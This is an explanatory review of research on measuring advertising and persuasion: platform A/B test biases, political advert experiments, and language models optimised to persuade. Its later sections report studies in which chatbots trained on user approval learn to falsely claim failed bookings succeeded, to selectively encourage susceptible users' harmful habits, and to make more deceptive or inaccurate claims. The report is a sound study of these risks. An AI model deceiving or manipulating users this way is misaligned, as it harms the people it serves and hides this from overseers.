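An advertiser who runs an A/B test on Facebook or Google can end up comparing two different audiences. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain how this "divergent delivery" happens. The platform first decides at random which advert each person is eligible to see. Most eligible people never see it, because the advert has to win an auction for space on their screen. The auction takes account of how relevant the platform expects the advert to be to that person, so even during the test each advert reaches the people it is expected to suit.

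In one of their examples, a landscape gardener wants to know whether to promote beautiful gardens or sustainable ones. Suppose the audience is half nature lovers and half home decorators, with the click rates below. The sustainable advert does badly with decorators, so the platform shows it mostly to nature lovers. The beautiful advert appeals to both groups, so its audience is more mixed.

| Advert | Click rate, nature lovers | Click rate, home decorators | Result with an even audience | Nature lovers in actual audience | Reported result |
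|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | 4.2% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 40% | 2.9% |
| Sustainable | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 80% | 3.4% |

The beautiful advert does better with both groups, yet the platform reports that the sustainable one did better overall, a reversal known as *Simpson's paradox*. With 10,000 showings of each advert, the false result would be statistically significant, and more showings would make it look more certain. The gardener cannot correct for the difference because the platform does not disclose which people it treats as nature lovers.

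Adding a group that sees no advert only partly helps. Platforms offer tests that withhold each advert from some of the people they would have shown it to, which gives a fair estimate of the advert's incremental effect on its own audience. But the gardener would then have one estimate for an audience of mostly nature lovers and another for a mixed audience, and comparing the two would still mix the effect of the message with differences between the audiences.

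Braun and Schwartz observed divergent delivery in 2018, when they used Facebook's testing tool to help the city of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 12 job adverts and two public service announcements, which Facebook showed 533,161 times to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for adverts about a domestic violence officer, which pictured mostly women, and 47.4% for adverts with a male patrol officer in the foreground. They made up 57.0% of the audience for an announcement showing children in a classroom, and 50.8% for one showing children on a sports field with male coaches. The researchers had not asked Facebook to treat men and women differently.

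These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they would distort most tests only slightly. Even if women were twice as likely as men to click on any job advert, the gap between 52.2% and 47.4% would change the overall click rate by only about 3%. The researchers worry that Facebook also selects people by traits it does not report, which may matter far more than gender. That is plausible, given how much data platforms hold on their users, but the Detroit test could not measure it.

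Whether divergent delivery matters depends on how the sender plans to use the result. If the gardener will keep running the winning advert on the same platform with the same targeting, they are paying for the combination of advert and audience, so the reported winner may well be the right choice. But the test can mislead them if they want to put the better message on posters or a website. According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), which summarises the work, the objection is to presenting such tests as balanced experiments, not to using them. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that academics also wrongly present them this way.

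The problem may also affect the adverts on X. Kurek and colleagues drew a separate random list of users for each advert, but X decided who on each list saw it. The persuasive CDC advert may have done better partly because X showed it to people who click more. Upworthy's headline tests mostly avoided this problem because its own website assigned headlines to visitors at random.

### Adverts matched to personality

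The dispute over one of the best-known studies of online persuasion is mainly about divergent delivery. In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that adverts work better when they match a person's personality. They used Facebook "likes" to find groups of people who were probably extraverted or introverted, or more or less open to new experiences, and wrote adverts to suit each group. For a beauty retailer, they wrote a lively, sociable version for extraverts and a quieter one for introverts. Matched adverts drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than unmatched ones. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that the experiments reached more than 3.5 million people, and notes that Matz and colleagues did not claim that every individual can be targeted successfully.

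Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the study was not a randomised experiment, because Facebook chose who within each group saw each advert. For example, Facebook could have shown the lively advert mainly to young women in the extraverted group and to a broader mix of people in the introverted group. If young women buy more beauty products anyway, that advert would have sold more to the extraverted group even if personality made no difference to how anyone responded.

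Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. This is partly convincing, because the optimisation would have had to favour the matched advert among both extraverts and introverts, and it would not have done so simply by showing one of the adverts to keener buyers in both groups. But Facebook optimised the delivery of each combination of advert and group separately, so it could have turned a small real effect into a large one. The study is reasonable evidence that personality targeting and Facebook's delivery together increased sales, but it cannot show how much of the increase came from matching the message to the person.

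In a separate critique, Sharp and colleagues argued that the findings refuted the effectiveness of psychological targeting. Matz and colleagues rejected this argument too, in *Reply to Sharp et al*.

Later work avoids the delivery problem by asking people directly, so no platform chooses who sees which advert. In one study in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, from 2024, participants rated machine-written iPhone adverts that appealed to different personality traits. After reading the advert written for extraverts, the amount people were willing to pay for the phone rose by $33 with each standard deviation of extraversion (95% confidence interval roughly $11 to $56). The equivalent figure for openness was $19, which was not clearly different from zero. Participants didn't have to spend any money, so they could name a price without intending to buy the phone.

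### Which proxies worked, and for what

How well a proxy did depended on the decision it was supposed to guide.

| Goal | Proxy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find likely buyers | Clicks | No better than chance in 58 banner campaigns |
| Find likely buyers | Site visits | Good, and better than past purchases when purchases are scarce |
| Find people an advert will influence | Purchases after seeing the advert | Misleading at eBay without a comparison group |
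| Gain followers | Clicks | Three follows from 118 clicks; ranking of adverts untested |
| Persuade each viewer of a video | Views | Slightly negative across 396 adverts |
| Persuade each viewer of a video | Comments, for a given number of views | Positive, but only just significant |
| Change political opinions | Clicks, likes, shares and viewing time | Unclear, with only 18 videos |

Site visits have the best record, and an advertiser can make them more useful by also counting them in a randomly chosen group that sees no advert. But they still measure interest in a product, and these studies give no evidence that they would work for a political message, where a visitor to a candidate's website may have already decided.

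Automated systems most often use clicks to choose between many wordings of one advert for one audience, and none of these studies tested that use. Tucker's adverts were for different products, and Swayable's videos were about different issues. Clicks might predict influence better among similar messages, because fewer other things vary, or worse, if the wordings differ mainly in how strongly they provoke curiosity. To find out, a platform would have to randomly assign a few hundred wordings of the same message and measure purchases or opinions among everyone who saw them.

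## Experiments that measured opinions and votes directly

Political campaigns already run roughly this kind of experiment, although they usually compare finished adverts instead of wordings. They pay a company to show each advert to several hundred people and then ask all of them how they intend to vote. The results indicate how much influence a sender can gain by optimising persuasion itself.

### Choosing adverts by their effect on voters

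*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 of these experiments, which 51 American campaign organisations commissioned from Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video adverts and about half a million respondents. Every advert supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican. Swayable randomly assigned each respondent to one of the adverts or to a public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving, and then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidates.

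The researchers had data from every experiment of this type that Swayable had run, which matters because campaigns may publicise only flattering results. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in the company, which gives them a reason to find testing worthwhile. The other four, one of whom had worked there in 2020, analysed the data independently.

| Elections | Respondents per advert | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
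|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 348 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The last column estimates how much the adverts differed, excluding variation due to chance. (The article's text gives 1.5 for 2018, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.) The 2018 average is the least reliable, because people who saw the public service announcement were more likely to skip questions or answer "no opinion". This problem matters less for comparisons between adverts.

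Across all the elections, the standard deviation of the adverts' true effects on vote choice and candidates' favourability was about half the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one advert in six is at least one and a half times as persuasive as the average. The selection formula implies that the best of ten adverts would be nearly 80% more persuasive than the average if the test identified it without error.

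The adverts' features gave little help in predicting which would be most persuasive without testing. Research assistants rated the adverts on features that academics or consultants consider important, such as tone, emotion, use of facts, and whether the speaker was a politician or an ordinary person. In 39 comparisons across elections, only one feature had a significant effect in the same direction every time. "Pushier" adverts in 2020 raised a candidate's favourability more, but did not reliably have a larger effect on vote choice, and the raters barely agreed on which adverts were pushy.

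Together, the main features explained between none and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. (The article's text gives the maximum as 32%, which the errata also correct.) The relationship between features and effects changed from one election to the next, so a campaign could learn it only by running tests in the current election. A reward model trained on data from an earlier election could fail for the same reason, though it might detect subtler features than the raters did.

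Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much testing adverts is worth to a US Senate campaign. They assumed that ordinary television advertising wins votes at $200 each, that a new advert costs $15,000 to make, and that a survey respondent costs $2.50. The simulated campaigns did best when they spent 10–13% of their media budget on making and testing adverts. The table shows the results for two budgets.

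| Total budget | Votes gained without testing | Extra votes from testing | Cost per vote with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | $152 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | $124 |

A campaign with five times as much money gets nearly ten times as many extra votes, because it can make and test more adverts, find a better one and show it to more people. The researchers conclude that testing compounds the influence of money in elections.

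This advantage is clearest when a rich campaign faces a poor one. If both sides are rich and test equally well, their gains should largely cancel out. Cheap machine-made adverts could help small campaigns test more variants, but the campaign with the larger budget would still buy more airtime.

The simulations also assume that every advert's effect shrinks by the same proportion outside the survey, about a hundredfold, so an average effect of 1.51 percentage points in a survey becomes about 0.015 points in the field. If the adverts that do best in surveys do no better than others on television, survey testing has no benefit. Hewitt and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this assumption, because that would require measuring the effects of many different adverts in the field.

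### Adverts in real elections

Field experiments measure what happens when people come across adverts in ordinary life. *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) reports one that used election results. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the researchers randomly assigned 210 Florida ZIP codes (postal areas) to one of two videos about gun control or to no advert, and they later compared the votes. A Democratic-leaning group spent $60,000 showing the videos on Facebook and Instagram, where they received 1.1 million views of at least three seconds. The estimated effect on the Democratic share of the vote was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85.

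That estimate is close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to 1.6 points, so the adverts could have had a large enough effect to decide a close race. Coppock and colleagues therefore combined their result with results from three earlier experiments, two of which had measured opinions in surveys. The average effect was 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Digital adverts probably win a few votes, but even the combined evidence is consistent with no effect.

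The Florida experiment also recorded clicks. A video about armed teachers drew clicks on 4.1% of its views, compared with 3.3% for one about a school lockdown, so a system optimising for clicks would have chosen the video about armed teachers. Its estimated effect on the vote was slightly lower (−0.16 points against 0.07), but the standard errors were about one point, too large to tell from the election results which video was more persuasive.

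One prominent pollster suggested that small field experiments expose people to too little campaigning to produce a measurable effect. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested far more exposure. In the eight months before the 2020 presidential election, Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit organisation, spent $8.9 million on social media adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. The experiment covered 2 million voters whom Acronym considered persuadable. Acronym did not target a control group of about 288,000 of them, and it showed the rest its adverts an average of 754 times each.

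Official records show who voted but not whom they voted for, so the experiment measured only turnout. The average effect was −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout appeared to rise by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fall by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

If the adverts affected both groups equally, chance would produce a gap of at least this size about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the researchers compared several kinds of voter and added this comparison after finding that party registration was missing for 72% of the sample. Even if every additional voter chose Biden and everyone the adverts discouraged from voting would have chosen Trump, the margin would have moved by only about 3,100 votes across the five states. The experiment could not detect people who switched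 candidates.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, did the opposite and removed political adverts. In a joint project with Meta, they randomly selected some of the participants, replaced the political adverts in their feeds with other adverts for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and compared them with participants whose feeds stayed the same. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, donations, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The results rule out a change in Trump's favourability of more than 0.024 standard deviations, and a change in turnout of more than about 0.7 percentage points. (The paper prints the turnout figure as 0.0069 "percentage points", but an experiment of this size could not be so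 precise, so it is almost certainly a proportion.)

This result is limited evidence against persuasion. Facebook users whose feeds stayed the same saw an average of 23 political adverts a week, and half of them saw about nine or fewer. Most presidential adverts reached people who already supported the party behind them. Only 26% of presidential adverts on Facebook aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. The experiment could also have missed a change of up to 2.7 points in the margin between Trump and Biden among the participants.

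### Why effects shrink outside surveys

Survey respondents are supposed to watch the whole advert, whereas only about one in ten of the Florida views reached the end of the video. Respondents answer questions about the candidate immediately afterwards, before they have forgotten the advert or heard from the other side. Some may guess what the experiment is for and give the answer they think the researchers want. During an election, an advert competes with news, conversations and opposing adverts, and many viewers have already decided how to vote.

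Showing an advert many times does not make up for this. If each of Acronym's 754 showings had added the 0.8 percentage points that an average presidential advert added in Swayable's surveys, the total would have been about 600 points, which is impossible.

A survey can exaggerate every advert's effect and still rank the adverts correctly, as long as inattention, delay and competition outside the survey weaken all the effects to the same degree. If they weaken some more than others, the ranking can be wrong. For example, an advert that builds up to a moving final scene may win in a survey but lose on Facebook to one that makes its point in three seconds.

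### Rewarding a chatbot for changing minds

Campaigns that test adverts choose between finished messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues went further in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), using measured changes of opinion to guide what a chatbot wrote. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults took part and 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues.

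Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers calculated the persuasion effect by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of a control group whose chatbot had not tried to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

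The reward model worked in three steps:

1. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a participant's opinion would change.
2. Each time the chatbot had to reply, it wrote at least 12 candidate replies.
3. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw the one with the highest score.

Kuaishou chooses its notifications in much the same way, but uses predicted clicks. The table compares the reward model with other ways of making the chatbot more persuasive.

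| Change | Added persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| Reward model, with open-source models | 2.3 points |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Training on the most persuasive past conversations | 0.3 points (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 points |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

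The reward model raised the effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 points. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a sender does not need the largest models to persuade people. The gain may be smaller with commercial models because their replies are more uniform, and searching among similar candidates helps little. Adding more candidates also has diminishing returns. Choosing from 20 instead of 12, as the researchers did in their last experiment, raises the expected top score by only about 15%.

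The figure for computing power is an average across all the models. Among commercial models, the researchers found no clear relationship between size and how persuasive a model was. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, so how a company refines a model can matter more than a tenfold increase in computing power. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

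Giving the model personal information about participants made it little more persuasive, even when the information included their age, politics and reasons for their opinion. Telling it to use facts worked better than any of the other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to participants' moral values. This instruction had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible.

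The changes were partly lasting. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The average presidential advert in Swayable's surveys had an effect of 0.8 points, although the participants and candidates were different.

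### Persuasive but less accurate

The reward model scored replies only by how much they would change opinions, so it did not penalise replies for false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Adding the reward model to open-source models lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

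The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy more. With it, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions and training used in each.

| Conversations | Persuasion effect | Claims per conversation | Inaccurate claims |
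|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.4 points | 5.6 | 16% |
| Expected to be most persuasive | 15.9 points | 22.1 | 30% |

This is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. Among participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, the effect in these conversations was 26.5 points.

The falsehoods do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, chatbots that made more claims changed more opinions, but making more inaccurate claims gave no further advantage. A separate study of elections in three countries also found no substantial gain from misleading people, according to a passage quoted in *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026). Perhaps chatbots that have to keep producing facts make false claims because they start to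 run out of true ones.

Extra claims probably explain only part of the reward model's success. When the researchers compared different instructions, each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open-source models, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 points of its 2.3-point gain. It seems to have selected replies for some other quality, which the researchers did not identify.

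Scoring messages by changes of opinion instead of clicks measures their influence, but not whether that influence is honest. If false claims add little persuasion, a sender could penalise them without losing much influence. For instance, training open-source models on persuasive past conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

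### Persuasion in everyday conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do in ordinary life. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that a message's total influence depends on both how many people it reaches and how much it changes each person's mind.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert and open persuasion by AI. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive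 conversation about universal basic income during the final survey.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the hidden persuasion and about 21 points with the conversation.

Limited reach accounts for a factor of about two in this tenfold gap, and a weaker message for a factor of about five:

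- **Reach.** Four in ten participants never had a conversation in which the subject came up, even though the researchers added features halfway through to encourage talk about economics. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those people, twice the overall figure.
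- **Strength.** That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments typically came to 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open one, and people had often heard them weeks before the survey.

The delay before the final survey seems to have mattered. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This comparison is tentative because the participants' own behaviour determined who was in the group.

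A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more forcefully than the one Velez and colleagues tested. They limited theirs to one or two sentences of argument per conversation, and they refined its instructions based on how often and how naturally it raised the subject, not on how many users it persuaded. Users still rated even this restrained version as more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

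### Changing minds and getting people to act

A change of opinion may be a poor measure of success if the sender wants people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate page. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

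The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions did not get the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this figure alone is not enough to conclude that the two effects are unrelated.

The results for particular strategies are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the chatbot to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but had about the same effect on signatures. In the second, this strategy changed opinions the most but raised the share of people who signed the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies, including asking people to plan when and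 how they would act, raised it by 23.7 points. A sender who chose a strategy by its effect on opinion would have lost about a third of the possible gain in signatures.

Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures rose most among those who did. A campaign trying to win over opponents should therefore measure their opinions, and one trying to mobilise supporters should measure whether they act. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid to talk to the chatbot, so the results may not carry over to harder tasks or to people who are free to leave the conversation.

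Unlike petition organisers, who can count signatures, campaigns cannot see how individuals vote. They have to rely on survey answers or, as in Florida, on the results for whole areas, where the effect of even a million views may be too small to measure.

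## Laboratory experiments in which a model learns to steer its audience

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on tens of thousands of conversations with real people. Few laboratories can collect that much data, so most experiments of this kind train a model against a simulated audience, another program that predicts how people would react. This is cheap and fast, and it lets researchers study harmful tactics without trying them on anyone. But a tactic that works on the simulated audience may fail with people.

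### Steering people in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did go on to test their system on people. They used three simple games and followed the same steps for each:

1. They trained a neural network on records of people playing the game normally, so that it could predict a player's next choice from what had happened so far.
2. They trained a second program, the "adversary", to steer this simulated player towards a chosen behaviour.
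3. They recruited new players online and had the adversary steer them.

In the first game, players chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever their choice carried a reward. The adversary had to make them prefer one square, the target. It decided before each turn which squares would carry a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not steer players by rewarding the target more often. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without steering.

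The adversary first rewarded the target square until a player had settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player missed most of them. The game never gave players false feedback, and the adversary misled them only by controlling which true information they saw.

The adversary had got the simulated player to choose the target 76.4% of the time, so about three-quarters of the steering effect carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people tested may have differed from those whose records trained the simulated player. They also note that an adversary can push the simulated player into situations missing from those records, where its predictions are poor. The simulated player has to resemble the real audience fairly closely. When the researchers trained an adversary on a standard learning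 algorithm instead of human records, it got the human-trained simulated player to choose the target only 58% of the time.

In the second game, players pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about the individual player. Even so, players made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

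The third game had ten rounds. In each round the player received 20 units of money and could entrust some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to give back. When they trained the adversary to maximise its own earnings, it repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When they used the same method with a fairer aim, to equalise earnings, the gap between the two sides shrank.

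These players had at most a few dollars at stake, and the adversary controlled rewards and the order of shapes, not arguments. The experiment shows that a program can learn from old records of people's choices how to steer them, but it does not estimate how well this would work with adverts.

### Training a chatbot on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, applied a similar idea to language. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already behaved safely in almost all of their tests, and repeated this cycle:

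1. The chatbot talks to a batch of simulated users.
2. A second language model plays the users and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as a "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth as a "thumbs down".
4. Training makes replies like those with a thumbs up more likely and replies like those with a thumbs down less likely.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight or a table, but the booking software always failed and only the chatbot could see the error message. Users gave low ratings when it reported the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users described a temptation such as gambling, drugs or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to give this encouragement, sometimes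 with practical advice. Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers made only some of the users susceptible. They gave the chatbot notes describing these users as gullible or too dependent on its advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

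A hypothetical example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and that encouraging a bad habit raises their ratings by three points and lowers everyone else's by three. If a chatbot could not tell users apart and encouraged everyone, its average rating would fall by 2.88 points, so training would remove the behaviour. If it could identify the susceptible users and encourage only them, its average rating would rise by 0.06 points, which a company watching the average might never notice.

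The chatbot learned to identify susceptible users without being told who they were. In one variant, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to treat people who liked red as susceptible. In another, the conversations began identically, and the chatbot had to infer from the user's replies whether they were susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

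Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Safety training.** They mixed in examples of safe behaviour from existing collections. This had little effect on the harmful replies, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.
- **Filtering.** They had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

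Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also detected the problem poorly. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. Such tests rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a company would have to examine conversations with the kinds of users the chatbot was trained on.

The researchers built the weakness into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that a model will learn to find and exploit such a weakness, not how common it is. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as booking software that always fails and, in one setting, users who always have a good experience after following harmful advice. No real users took part, but Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models that learned from feedback misled human raters about factual and coding answers.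 A 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users suggests that the risk extends beyond the laboratory.

### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closest to the way an advertiser would train a system. The title comes from an essay about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks:

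- **Sales:** write a pitch for an electronics product, based on its Amazon description.
- **Elections:** write a short speech for a congressional candidate, based on the candidate's biography.
- **Social media:** write a post about a news article that will get as many likes as possible.

In every task, the model had instructions to stay faithful to the source. It wrote two messages for each source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with assigned personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member read both messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

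In the simpler training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. In the other, *text feedback*, it also learns to predict what the audience wrote about the two messages. Training minimises the average of

−log π(m\*|a) − λ Σᵢ log π(tᵢ|a, m₁, m₂)

Here a is the source, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, m\* is the winner, and tᵢ is what audience member i wrote. π gives the probability that the model writes a given text. Text feedback sets λ to 1, while rejection fine-tuning leaves out the second term. Text feedback was slightly more effective on average, but not in every case.

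El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources per task. Their abstract, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

The gains are percentage points above an even split. For example, the simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, which is a gain of 6.3 points. The harms are relative increases in the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, and most of these shares were small. The gain and the harm in a pair do not always come from the same trained model.

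| Task | Gain | Source of the gain | Harm | Source of the harm | Messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +6.3 points | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +14.0% | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | +4.9 points | Llama, text feedback | +22.3% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Social media | +7.5 points | Qwen, text feedback | +188.6% | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% → 4.79% |

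Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive pitches, from 2.28% to 2.41%. The elections result looks slightly worse when both figures come from the same model, because the Llama model that gained 4.9 points had a 26.2% rise in disinformation.

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more flagged pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked every pitch three times. In two checks it flagged 26 of the 1,024 pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other check. If training made no difference, a gap as large as the average across the three checks would occur by chance nearly two times in three. For the rise in disinformation in the elections task, the probability is about one in four. The social media increase is much too large to be due to chance.

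"Disinformation" also had a narrow meaning, because GPT-4o checked only for numbers that did not appear in the source. It would therefore flag a true statistic from elsewhere and miss a false claim that contained no number. One flagged post reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the article gave the toll as at least 78. On small samples, human judgements matched GPT-4o's in 18 of 20 cases for four of the five harms, and in 16 of 20 for encouraging unsafe behaviour.

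Training did not always increase harm. With text feedback, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the posts won more often. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With this audience, the trained models usually had a larger advantage over the untrained ones, but harm rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 for the original audience. Populist language in the elections task and misrepresentation in sales rose every time, while results for the other harms were mixed.

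Most of the persuasive gain must have come from something other than the flagged deception. Llama's text feedback training added 0.32 flagged pitches per hundred. Even if these pitches always won, instead of winning half the time, they would account for only 0.16 points of the 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the extra disinformation could account for at most about a fifth of the gain. Subtler exaggeration that GPT-4o missed may have contributed more. Still, these figures fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasive chatbots became less accurate, but their false claims added little persuasion.

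A seller that trains a model like this wins more customers if its rival does not. If the rival trains one too, each wins half of the customers again, but customers see more deceptive pitches than before. This is the "bargain" of the title. The experiment measured the first seller's advantage but did not follow rivals through repeated rounds of training, so it is unknown whether deception would keep growing.

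### How closely simulated audiences resemble people

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written before training and one after. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%.

The match is less certain than it looks. About 19 people judged each pair of pitches, and they may have agreed about which pitches were good, so the 925 choices may not have been independent. El and Zou treated them as independent when they calculated that chance would produce such a strong preference about once in 6,400 tests. If the true preference varied between products with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would reach down to about 50%. The participants also bought nothing, and the test did not measure whether they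 preferred the deceptive pitches in particular.

Other evidence suggests that language models are poor stand-ins for people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and then mark any reply that changes their mind. They asked eight language models to play the person who wrote the post and decide whether each reply would change that person's mind, using 3,016 pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful reply. The models were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o-mini, which El and Zou used as their audience, agreed least with people. Some of the unsuccessful replies may have gone unread, which would make the models look worse than they are.

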